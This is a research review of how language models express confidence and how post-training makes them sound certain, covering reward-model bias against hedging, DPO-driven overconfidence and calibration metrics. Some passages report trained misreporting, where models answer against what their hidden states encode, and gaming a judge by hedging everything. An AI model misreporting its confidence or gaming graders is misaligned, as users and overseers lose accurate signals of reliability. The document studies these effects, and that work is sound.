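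The study borrows from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to measure how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Here the "signal" is that an answer is right. The main measure is

I(correctness; confidence) / H(correctness)

H is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right before seeing the model's confidence, and I is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes. The ratio I/H is 0 if confidence removes none of the uncertainty and 1 if it removes all of it. Suppose a model is right half the time and uses two confidence levels equally often. If 80% of its high-confidence answers and 20% of its low-confidence answers are right, the ratio is 0.28.

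The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 overall on trivia questions, and all four scored lowest in science and technology. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored much lower there (0.14) than in geography, its next-lowest domain (0.24). The gap between the two lowest domains was tiny for Gemma-2-9B (0.079 against 0.084) and small for the base version of Llama-3-8B. Three models scored highest in popular culture and the fourth in sport.

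Both studies found poor results for science, even though one used stated confidence on exam questions and the other used token probabilities on trivia. That agreement is suggestive, but the trivia study had only 634 science questions, and its models are small and now old.

Such results can also be fragile. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence was, with no exceptions among the four models. The third version, from July 2026, withdrew this claim because the automatic scorer had often marked correct answers wrong when they appeared inside a longer sentence. It had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, the accuracy of the wordiest model, Mistral 7B, rose from 43% to 56%, and its confidence dropped from the most informative of the four to the third most informative. The inverse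 relationship weakened on the trivia questions and disappeared on a second set of questions. The finding about science and technology held and became more uniform, although the new scorer still rejects some correct answers.

Even an imperfect confidence signal is useful. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest token probabilities, the accuracy of the Llama-3-8B base model rose from 48% to 74%. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B, whose confidence was the least informative, rose from 63% to 80%.

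### Self-knowledge or a general sense of difficulty

A model might detect some of its errors only because it has a general idea of which questions are hard for language models. Moran and Whiting compared yes-or-no judgments between pairs of models, and their results suggest this explanation.

Moran and Whiting used Kendall's tau to measure how well differences in these judgments predicted differences in success. Tau is 1 if the more confident model always does better, −1 if it always does worse and 0 if confidence makes no difference. The average over all pairs of models was 0.037 for general-knowledge questions and 0.025 for olympiad mathematics. Even these small values may not reflect self-knowledge, because tau will be positive if one model knows more and says yes more often, even if neither model can tell which questions it will get right. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of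 similar accuracy, the effect disappeared except on one set of mathematics problems, where reasoning models had been solving the problem before they answered.

They also asked selected models about each question 20 times and used the share of yes answers to predict which questions the model would get right. They compared this with the average opinion of all the models in the study. The group's opinion predicted better in six of seven cases and practically as well in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the model's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.75 for the group's.

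This comparison is somewhat unfair to the individual model, since averaging many opinions removes individual judges' errors. A person with real self-knowledge might also predict their exam results less well than a panel of 20 teachers could. The pairwise test avoids this problem, but its yes-or-no answers hide differences in confidence. Two models that would have given 95% and 70% both answer yes.

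The sense of difficulty that models share is also much less useful in some domains than in others. On general knowledge, the questions that models tended to consider hard were often the ones they got wrong, with a correlation of 0.59, but on a set of legal reasoning tasks the correlation was 0.04. When asked in advance how they would do on legal tasks, models predicted their results about as well as chance, and one version of Google's Gemini Flash did slightly worse.

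An experiment by Kadavath and colleagues suggests that models may have a little more self-knowledge. They took two models of the same design, trained on different text, and looked only at trivia questions that one could answer and the other couldn't. Model A's average P(IK) was 46% on questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model B could answer. Model B's average was 48% on the questions only it could answer and 41% on those only model A could. The gap, about six points on average, indicates that each model had some information specific to itself.

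When the researchers trained each model to predict both its own results and the other's, model B predicted its own results better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.85, but the two predicted A's results equally well. Ashuach and colleagues similarly found that probes on hidden states had a modest advantage on the model's own factual answers. Training can apparently bring out a small amount of private information that models don't use when simply asked.

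### The discrimination gap

Yona and colleagues argue that models have some ability to detect their own errors, but too little to eliminate them. They call this shortfall a discrimination gap. Calibration doesn't close it, because a model can correctly estimate that 25% of its answers are wrong without being able to identify which ones.

Their argument depends on how much a model's confidence in right answers overlaps with its confidence in wrong ones. They conclude from published studies of factual questions that AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates the two, usually lies between 0.70 and 0.85. One method averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o mini scored only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

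In the simulation described earlier, a confidence threshold strict enough to cut the errors in 100 answers from 25 to five also removed 52% of the right answers, leaving the user with 36 right answers, five wrong ones and 59 refusals.

A simple model reproduces this figure. Suppose the confidence of right answers and of wrong answers each follows a bell curve, with the same spread but different averages. The share of right answers that survive a threshold catching 80% of the errors is

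share kept = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 0.84)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and 0.84 is the point with 80% of the curve below it. The table applies the formula to several values of AUROC, always starting from 25 errors in 100.

| AUROC | Example | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 0.655 | Formal reasoning in the Atlas | 61% |
| 0.71 | Simulation by Yona and colleagues | 52% |
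| 0.75 | Applied subjects in the Atlas | 46% |
| 0.85 | Top of the usual range | 27% |
| 0.95 | Above any method they found for such questions | 7% |

The simulation by Yona and colleagues gives similar results at the top of the table's range, with under 5% of correct answers lost at 0.95 and above. The differences between the Atlas groups therefore matter in practice. Under a single limit of five errors in 100, a model would refuse many more questions it could answer in formal reasoning than in applied subjects, even if it were equally accurate in both.

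Yona and colleagues add that the missing information may not exist inside the model. Probes for truthfulness often fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. Researchers have also trained models to confess to breaking rules. This worked for deliberate violations but not for factual errors, because a model can't confess to an error it has no way of recognizing.

#### Whether better probes would find more

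One reply is that a low AUROC may reflect a poor measurement method. Neural networks may learn to represent whether a statement is true, since that helps to predict text, and researchers may not yet have found the best way to read that representation. On this view, an AUROC of 0.85 shows only the limit of present methods.

Some results support this. In the experiment on transfer, training on more tasks raised the AUROC of P(IK) on school mathematics from 0.62 to 0.75, although neither version was trained on those problems. The legal tasks give even clearer support. Gemini Flash's own judgment had an AUROC of 0.47, but Moran and Whiting's crude classifier reached 0.79 using the question and the model's reasoning about whether it could answer. However, the classifier learned from examples of the model's successes and failures, a record that the model itself lacks. It reached 0.66 from the question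 alone, so part of its success probably came from learning which kinds of legal task the model fails at.

There is also evidence that a signal of uncertainty can be present but too weak to affect the output. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* describes an experiment that gave Qwen3-4B short puzzles, such as one about a pencil that could be in either of two boxes. In 34 cases the model stated a location flatly when it should have written "might". Strengthening 20 internal features linked to uncertainty corrected 32 of these errors, but only one of 241 errors in numerical confidence. The puzzles contain everything needed to see that the answer is uncertain, so they show little about whether a model can detect that it has misremembered an article number.

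Yona and colleagues accept that better probes may reduce this drawback, but doubt that they will remove it for rare facts. They seem more likely to be right about questions like the Saudi example, where a false memory may look just like a true one inside the network. But the range of 0.70 to 0.85 summarizes the methods tried so far, and the argument doesn't prove that later methods can't exceed it.

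Only one of the two abilities, detecting errors within a domain, has solid support, and that ability is partial. There is little evidence that models know which domains they are weak in, beyond a rough sense of what is hard for language models in general. A likely reason is that producing an answer leaves traces, such as low token probabilities or answers that change between samples, whereas judging a whole domain requires a record of past results. Adding up a model's confidence in single answers doesn't replace that record, because the traces show which answers are less reliable than others, not how often answers of that kind are right. For example, a model may rank its answers about Saudi law by reliability quite sensibly and still be 40 points too confident in all of them.

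## How preference training discourages expressions of doubt

A chatbot that can detect some of its own errors could hedge the answers it is least sure of, but chatbots rarely hedge unless asked. Preference training is probably part of the reason. Developers train a reward model on raters' preferences, then use it to train the language model. Over these two steps, a slight dislike of hedging among raters can become a much stronger pressure against it.

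### Raters and an early reward model

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) traced this pressure through each step, using chatbots from 2023. They asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, to answer 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, with 49 different instructions. They searched the answers for phrases that strengthen a claim ("I'm 100% certain") or weaken it ("I'm not sure, maybe"), and counted answers with no such phrase as plain statements.

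Only about 5% of the models' answers to bare questions expressed any confidence or doubt. That rose to about 65% when the instructions asked for it, and six of the nine models gave emphatic answers more often than hedged ones. Hedged answers were right 32% of the time, compared with 53% for emphatic ones, so the hedges carried some information.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people read these phrases. They showed 25 participants questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of an AI's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants relied on emphatic openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain ones about as often. After a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. A plain statement therefore sounds confident even without words that express confidence.

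To find where the habit begins, the researchers compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 from different stages of training. Base and instruction-tuned versions used hedges more often than emphatic language, and versions that had been through RLHF did the reverse. Only the GPT-3 family had a separate version for the imitation stage, so the evidence that RLHF in particular causes the change comes from that family alone.

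Next, they used a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, to score 30 common phrasings on 183 questions about capitals. Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The human choices behind such scores were much less lopsided. In the comparisons used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters dislike expressions of doubt but don't particularly favor certainty.

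These counts don't control for the quality of the texts. In the first experiment, hedged answers were wrong more often than emphatic ones, so a rater who cared only about correctness would also reject hedged answers more often. Some of the apparent dislike of hedging may therefore be a preference for correct answers. But a reward model that learns to penalize hedging itself will also penalize it when the doubt is warranted.

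### What the score gap means

Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, so one can read r_A − r_B as the log-odds that A wins. The gap between plain and hedged statements is 4.03 − (−1.86) = 5.89. Since e^5.89 is about 361, the odds that the plain answer wins would be about 361 to 1, or 99.7%. By the same formula, a plain answer would beat an emphatic one 96% of the time.

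The raters' preference was much weaker. If "9% less often" means nine percentage points, they preferred plain texts to hedged ones in about 55% of comparisons, which corresponds to a gap of only 0.2. This may be partly because the raters compared whole texts that differed in many ways, whereas the test answers about capitals differed in little except tone. The 99.7% figure is therefore best treated as an extreme case.

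### Newer reward models

In a more recent study, *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the same OpenAssistant model, which showed a milder effect this time. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer.

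The table shows how often three of the models preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer to the plain version. A model whose preferences were unaffected by hedging would score 50%, and one that followed the ideal ranking would score 100%.

| Reward model | School mathematics | MMLU | PlausibleQA (factual questions) | BigBench (mixed tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |
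| AllenAI, 8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| Skywork Llama, 8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

The OpenAssistant model scored the unhedged version higher between 61% and 73% of the time, a clear bias but well below 99.7%. The Skywork model penalized hedging much more, even though it led a public ranking of reward models when Fein and colleagues tested it, so progress in reward models hasn't removed the bias. Hedging a right answer also made the five models 22.6% less likely, on average, to rank it above a wrong one.

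The bias seems to be fairly simple inside the network. Fein and colleagues found a direction in the reward models' hidden states that corresponds to hedging, and removed it before the models computed their scores. The models then tended to prefer plain wording when they could pick out the right answer and hedged wording when they could not.

Reward models also favor responses that state high confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), Leng, Huang and colleagues took pairs of responses that raters had compared and added a random confidence score to each, either low (0 to 3 out of 10) or high (7 to 10). When they gave the same response a high score in one version and a low score in another, the models they tested consistently preferred the version with the high score, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the response. One of these was a language model trained by direct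 preference optimization (DPO), which learns from raters' comparisons without a separate reward model, so training without a reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

Developers can also discourage hedging by adding penalties to the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues, without testing it directly, that a penalty on long answers also removes hedges, because hedges take up words. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes hedges deliberately. It allows a certain number of words such as "possibly" and "might", depending on the length of the description. Each extra one cuts the reward by about 10%, and five extra ones cut it by 39%. The penalty is meant to stop models from hedging everything to get past the judge, which is a real risk, but it counts hedges without checking whether they are attached to the doubtful claims.

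### Why guessing pays

Separately from preference training, test grading rewards guessing, as Kalai and colleagues describe. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, an answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so answering scores better than declining whenever p is above zero. A blind guess on a question with four options, for example, earns a quarter of a point on average.

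Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its scoring guide may rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains errors. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that none of the four tests it examines gives credit for declining to answer. It adds that such tests can influence models even when nobody trains on them, because test scores affect which models succeed.

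The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a confidence threshold stated in the question. The expected score from answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only when p is above t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline.

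A model can adapt to a penalty only if the threshold is stated. Stating it also lets researchers check the model's behavior without asking for a number, by raising the threshold and seeing whether the model declines more questions.

Penalizing wrong answers during training has the intended effect only roughly. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics with a reward that made answering worthwhile only above 75% accuracy. The trained model declined 11% of the problems it had previously solved in at most five of eight attempts, and 1% of the others. It still answered most of the problems on which its earlier record was below the threshold, though training may have improved its chances on some of them. With a higher penalty, it declined even problems it had always solved.

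The same study shows that a reward can change a model's answers without erasing what it represents internally. Bottman and Oblomkov gave models logic puzzles that asked whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. Models always received some reward for answering "it follows", even without a valid proof, but were rewarded for "it doesn't follow" only if they also gave a correct list of everything that did follow. When the reward for an unproven "it follows" was high enough, models drifted towards giving that answer every time. Yet on the easier puzzles, a linear probe fitted before this training could still read the true answer from the hidden states. This is a clear case of trained misreporting, though only in self-contained puzzles.

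### From high confidence to uniform confidence

A penalty on hedging explains why a model sounds sure, but not by itself why it sounds equally sure in law and in science. In the earlier formula for confidence in a domain, c = m + k + b(a − m), the penalty raises k, which is the same in every domain, but uniform confidence also requires a small b.

A grading rule that doesn't penalize wrong answers comes closer to explaining uniform confidence. Under such a rule, a model scores best by always answering, whether it is 5% or 95% confident, so training or selecting on that score doesn't encourage it to decline more often in its weak domains. The rule affects wording much less, because a grader will usually give the mark for "possibly Article 29" if the article number is right.

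#### A ceiling on confidence

A constant pressure can produce uniform wording by pushing every domain up against a limit. Preference training usually maximizes reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. If a plain answer scores Δ points more than a hedged version of the same answer, training that fully optimizes this objective multiplies the odds of plain wording by e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the drift penalty.

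Suppose a model hedges 10% of its answers in science and 50% in law, and training multiplies the odds of an unhedged answer by 20 in both. The model will then hedge about 0.6% of its science answers and 4.8% of its law answers. The gap shrinks from 40 percentage points to about four, even though the model has lost no information about either domain. Few users would notice the remaining gap. Differences in stated confidence could shrink in the same way, and rounding to 95 or 100 would hide much of what remained. This mechanism is conjecture until someone measures hedging by subject before and after preference training.

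Results from Leng and colleagues allow a partial check for stated confidence. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on six sets of questions, which it had to answer without writing out its working. The mean confidence figures in the table are estimates, calculated as for GPT-4o mini by adding calibration error to accuracy. The last column shows the model after training with one of their corrected rewards.

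| Question set | Accuracy before preference training | Implied confidence before | Implied confidence after | After the corrected version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 12% | 98% | 99% | 91% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 41% | 87% | 89% | 79% |
| Professional subjects | 48% | 91% | 91% | 81% |
| Counting objects | 48% | 99% | 100% | 95% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72% | 93% | 94% | 82% |
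| SciQ (school science) | 87% | 97% | 98% | 94% |

Confidence was already near its maximum and unrelated to accuracy before preference training. Ordinary preference training raised it by only about one point on average. In these results, calibration error fell on four of the six sets because accuracy rose more than confidence did, although Leng and colleagues describe calibration as getting worse at this stage. Their Mistral model also started with implied confidence between 90% and 100% on every set.

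Averages can hide a change in the spread of answers. In a separate comparison on CommonsenseQA, Leng and colleagues found that models used a wider range of confidence scores before preference training and mostly the top of the scale afterwards. Still, the table is hard to reconcile with the view that preference training created the uniformity between domains. The imitation stage may have created it instead. If its example answers came from chatbots that had already been through preference training, a new model could learn to sound as confident as they do by copying them, but this is also conjecture.

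The remedies have a similar limit. In the first, Leng and colleagues gave the reward model further training so that a high confidence score improved the rating of responses that raters had chosen and lowered the rating of those they had rejected. The second, used in the last column of the table, leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score:

r = r₀ + 2(r₀ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here r₀ is the score of the response without its confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points to a response that scores one point above average and subtracts 0.8 points from a response that scores one point below.

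This lowered implied confidence by about eight points on average, with little effect on accuracy or general chat performance. But the model still stated about 91% confidence in school mathematics, where it was right about a tenth of the time, and a line fitted to confidence against accuracy stayed almost flat. This is probably because neither remedy checks whether an answer is true. Both rely on raters' choices or the reward model's score, and a reward model that can't distinguish Article 26 from Article 29 has no basis for rewarding doubt about one of them.

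#### Raters who cannot check the answer

Another conjecture is that the pressure to sound confident is greatest in specialist subjects. A rater who knows some physics will reject a confident mistake about the winds, but probably can't check an article number in Saudi law and may choose the answer that sounds more authoritative. If so, k would be larger in the domains where mistakes are hardest to spot. Where the model is also weak in those domains, the added pressure would cancel out the drop in confidence that should occur there.

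Some evidence makes this plausible. The participants who didn't know the capitals relied almost entirely on tone, although they were deciding whether to trust an answer, not which answer was better. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that raters often form a preference on the spot from whatever cues are present, but its data concern judgments of harm. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fluent wrong answers among the things raters mistakenly prefer, and says raters' judgments vary with expertise. It also notes that people may prefer cautious answers where safety is at stake, which in medicine would instead encourage expressions of doubt.

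The reward-model results from Fein and colleagues don't support the conjecture. All three models in the table above penalized hedging most heavily in school mathematics, where raters can check answers most easily. But reward models aren't raters, and people may just expect a sum to have a definite answer. A direct test would have the same raters compare plain and hedged answers in subjects they know and subjects they don't.

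### Evidence that post-training helps

Some evidence suggests that models' stated confidence remains at least partly informative after preference training. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues tested models trained with RLHF, including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, on trivia, school science and common misconceptions. The models' stated confidence was typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the calibration error. But post-training may itself have distorted those probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that stated confidence improved during training.

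*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages. It covered 23 model versions from five families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning improved the calibration of confidence expressed in numbers or words. It worsened the calibration of confidence measured by token probabilities and repeated sampling, although both measures became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

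This contradicts the simple claim that post-training makes expressed confidence unreliable. Terranova and colleagues attribute it to tuned models being better at following instructions and producing the requested format. A base model asked for a percentage may continue the text with a number that has little to do with its answer. Such numbers can be low without being informative, and the same may be true of the hedges that Zhou and colleagues found in base models. A base model can hedge more often than a tuned model and still be worse calibrated.

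The improvement also started from a low level, and stated percentages remained the worst calibrated of the signals Terranova and colleagues compared. When they removed the answer options for five of the tuned models, the models got about 25% of the questions right and their hedged wording had a calibration error of 49 points.

In this comparison, "instruction-tuned" covers everything that separates a released chat model from its base version, so preference training could have made expressed confidence worse even if the imitation stage more than made up for it. Separating the two effects requires checkpoints from between the stages, which Leng and colleagues had for their small models. Outsiders know even less about the leading models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the developers' reports for nine recent families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found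 no calibration results.

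## What post-training does to the underlying probabilities

Preference training may make a model's answer probabilities a worse guide to where it is unsure, rather than only teaching it to leave out hedges. Early evidence came from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted the model's answer probabilities against its accuracy on part of the MMLU exam, before and after post-training. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.7 before RLHF, evidently in percentage points, which is close to perfect. After post-training, the fit was clearly worse. Researchers still cite these plots, but they cover one model and one exam, and a single curve can't show whether law and science were each well calibrated.

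A base model has good reason to be calibrated. During pretraining, it pays a penalty of −ln p when it gives probability p to the token that actually comes next. If that token follows passages of a certain kind in a share q of cases, the average penalty is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q, so the penalty is strictly proper, like the Brier score. Mei and colleagues point out that the usual rewards in reinforcement learning are not strictly proper.

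The argument concerns single tokens, but *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) extends it to meanings. The paper predicts that a base model answering without written reasoning will be calibrated over groups of answers that mean the same thing, and it found this even in models with under a billion parameters. It also found that the base version of Mistral 7B and a version trained by imitation were better calibrated than a version further trained with direct preference optimization (DPO).

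Post-training can damage calibration even without raters who dislike hedging. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on the same data with several methods. Imitation gave well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and reinforcement learning made calibration worse. For DPO on multiple-choice tasks, the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected one was a random wrong label, so the training objective itself must have caused some of the harm.

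### Near-certain errors before and after tuning

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues compared five open base models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 trivia questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which draws on Wikidata, and 9,758 from TriviaQA, whose questions were written by quiz enthusiasts. The researchers took the length-corrected token probability of each model's most likely answer as its confidence, and counted the wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. One tuned model named Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan with 98.7% confidence.

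The table shows each figure before and after tuning. The fourth column, calculated from the published counts, gives the share of all answers at 95% or more that were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Errors at 95% or more | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 97 → 1,366 | 4% → 25% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 50 → 1,768 | 3% → 26% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
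| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 38 → 596 | 3% → 11% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 56 → 560 | 3% → 11% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 104 → 2,061 | 4% → 23% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

Near-certain errors became 10 to 35 times as common after tuning, partly because the tuned models give more answers of every kind a very high probability. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, near-certain right answers also rose, from 1,406 to 4,996, but errors rose much faster. Answers given a probability of 95% or more should be wrong at most 5% of the time, a standard that all five base models met and none of the tuned models did.

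The grading seems sound, since two annotators checked 500 of the near-certain errors and confirmed 493. The drop in accuracy accounts for about ten of the 24 points by which LLaMA-3.1-8B's ECE rose, but it is harder to interpret because another table in the same paper shows this model's accuracy rising after tuning, from 32% to 43% on PopQA and from 49% to 62% on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-8B, near-certain errors increased 35-fold in the main comparison but tenfold in a later one. Every comparison between a base model and its finished tuned version shows a change in the same direction, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

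Huang and colleagues also followed the Tülu 3 version of LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training.

| Stage | Right at 95% or more, share of all questions | Wrong at 95% or more, share of all questions | Share of near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Imitation | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
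| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

Every stage added near-certain errors, including imitation, which did little harm in the experiments with Mistral 7B and Qwen3-4B. Perhaps imitation calibrates a model mainly for the kinds of questions in its training examples. In a similar series built on Mistral 7B, the measure was less reliable because the model answered in whole sentences after imitation training, and unpredictable filler words lowered its average token probability. It made only 13 errors at 95% or more, compared with 186 for the base model, but with the threshold at 80%, it made 1,473, compared with 1,341 for the base model.

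### The effect of the chat format

A tuned model normally receives a question wrapped in markers that separate the user's turn from its own. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in this format, so the format might cause the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense offer some support for this, reporting that tuned models are much more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

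Huang and colleagues tested this by giving tuned models only the question and a cue for the answer, without chat markers. The table shows how many wrong answers the models assigned a probability of 95% or more.

| Model | Base | Tuned, chat format | Tuned, bare question | Bare question compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 13.7 times |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 6.0 times |
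| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 4.1 times |

Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the near-certain errors that tuning had added in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in LLaMA-3-8B. The tuned models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many of these errors as the base models, so training had changed the probabilities themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that this change accounts for most of the overconfidence, but the size of the reductions makes that doubtful. The prompts also weren't quite equivalent, because those for the base models included an instruction and two worked examples.

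*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that ordinary rewording of a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version.

### Where the certainty appears

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's repeated answers to a question disagree, after grouping those with the same meaning:

H = −Σⱼ sⱼ ln sⱼ

where sⱼ is the share of samples in group j. Ten matching answers give zero, and an even split between two answers gives about 0.69. Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and 0.51, almost chance, in tuned ones. When they resampled the tuned models' near-certain errors ten times, 68% were stable, with the model repeating the same false name.

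The paper doesn't break down the two AUROC figures. Its detailed results for agreement between samples cover only answers at 95% or more, where the AUROC was 0.52 to 0.54. This excludes most of the answers that vary between samples, so a low AUROC is unsurprising. Even there, the spread of probabilities over the whole vocabulary in the last layer had an AUROC of 0.69 for Mistral-7B and 0.73 for Qwen3-8B, so some weak signal remained.

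The researchers used the logit lens to find where the certainty arises. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 in Mistral-7B, and only the last one produces the output. The logit lens applies the final output step to the hidden states of earlier layers to estimate roughly which token the model would choose at each point. A logit is the model's score for a token before it is converted to a probability. If only two tokens were competing, the gap between their logits would determine the leading token's probability, just as a gap between reward scores does in the Bradley–Terry formula. A gap of 0.3 gives 57% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. In Mistral-7B, the average gap stayed at or below 0.3 through roughly the first 85% of the layers, then passed 4 within about three layers. Near-certain right answers followed the same path, as did the base model's few near-certain answers.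 The late jump therefore shows where certainty forms but can't be used to identify false answers. The logit lens may also misread earlier layers, which may not represent tokens in the same way as the last one.

The researchers next trained linear probes on the hidden states to separate near-certain right answers from near-certain wrong ones. After ten passes of DPO through the training data, the probes had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.80, depending on the layer, almost the same as before. (The paper labels the starting point "base", a term it also uses for the already tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, so the comparison may show only that further DPO did no harm.)

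This qualifies their larger claim that post-training replaces doubt with certainty. The output probabilities become much less useful as a warning, but the hidden states keep information about which answers are likely to be wrong. That supports a version of trained misreporting in which the distortion happens before the model writes anything. Hidden states that mark an answer as doubtful don't necessarily contain the correct one, however. When Mistral-7B made a near-certain error on PopQA, the first token of the correct answer typically ranked 42nd among its candidates, compared with sixth on the better-known facts in TriviaQA. A probe might therefore flag "Article 26" as doubtful without any trace of "Article 29" to replace it.

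### Why preference training keeps widening the gap

DPO adjusts a model to reduce the loss

−ln σ(βΔ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and β sets how strongly the model is tied to its starting point. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ), which is negative for every finite Δ, so increasing Δ always reduces the loss further. The slope gets shallower as Δ grows, because σ(−βΔ) falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.018 at βΔ = 4 and 0.0003 at βΔ = 8, but it never reaches zero.

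Disagreement among raters could limit how large βΔ grows in training. If the same pair of answers appeared many times and raters split 80 to 20, the average loss would be lowest at βΔ = ln 4, or about 1.4. Preference data usually lack this limit because each pair appears only once, with a single winner. Imitation training has a natural limit because people phrase the same thing in different ways, so the best prediction for most words is well below 100%.

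The proof covers only the pairs used in training, but in an experiment with Mistral-7B, the wider gaps carried over to unrelated trivia. Over ten passes of DPO, the average gap at the first token of the model's trivia answers grew from 3.61 to 4.51. DPO caused no such growth in Qwen3-8B.

Huang and colleagues' remedy is to cap βΔ. Once a pair reaches the cap, widening the gap further no longer reduces the loss. The cap is

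M_max = 3.8 × exp(−H / ln V)

where H is the starting model's entropy over the next token and V is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. It is 3.8 where the starting model was certain and falls to about 1.4 where it had no idea, so training pushes least where the model knew least.

After one pass, the cap reduced near-certain errors by only 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35.3%, from 2,409 to 1,559, and accuracy was 47.6% instead of 43.8%. Most of the benefit came from preventing the harm of prolonged DPO, since the model with the cap made about as many of these errors as it had before this training (1,615). ECE still rose from 0.279 after the first pass to 0.363 after the tenth, and the cap can't undo overconfidence from earlier stages.

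### From trivia to subject areas

The models in this study have 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than leading models. Huang and colleagues break their results down by popularity instead of subject. Near-certain errors were most common for people and things whose Wikipedia pages get between 10 and 10,000 views a month. This suggests that such errors would be most common in specialist domains full of obscure facts, but the study doesn't test this.

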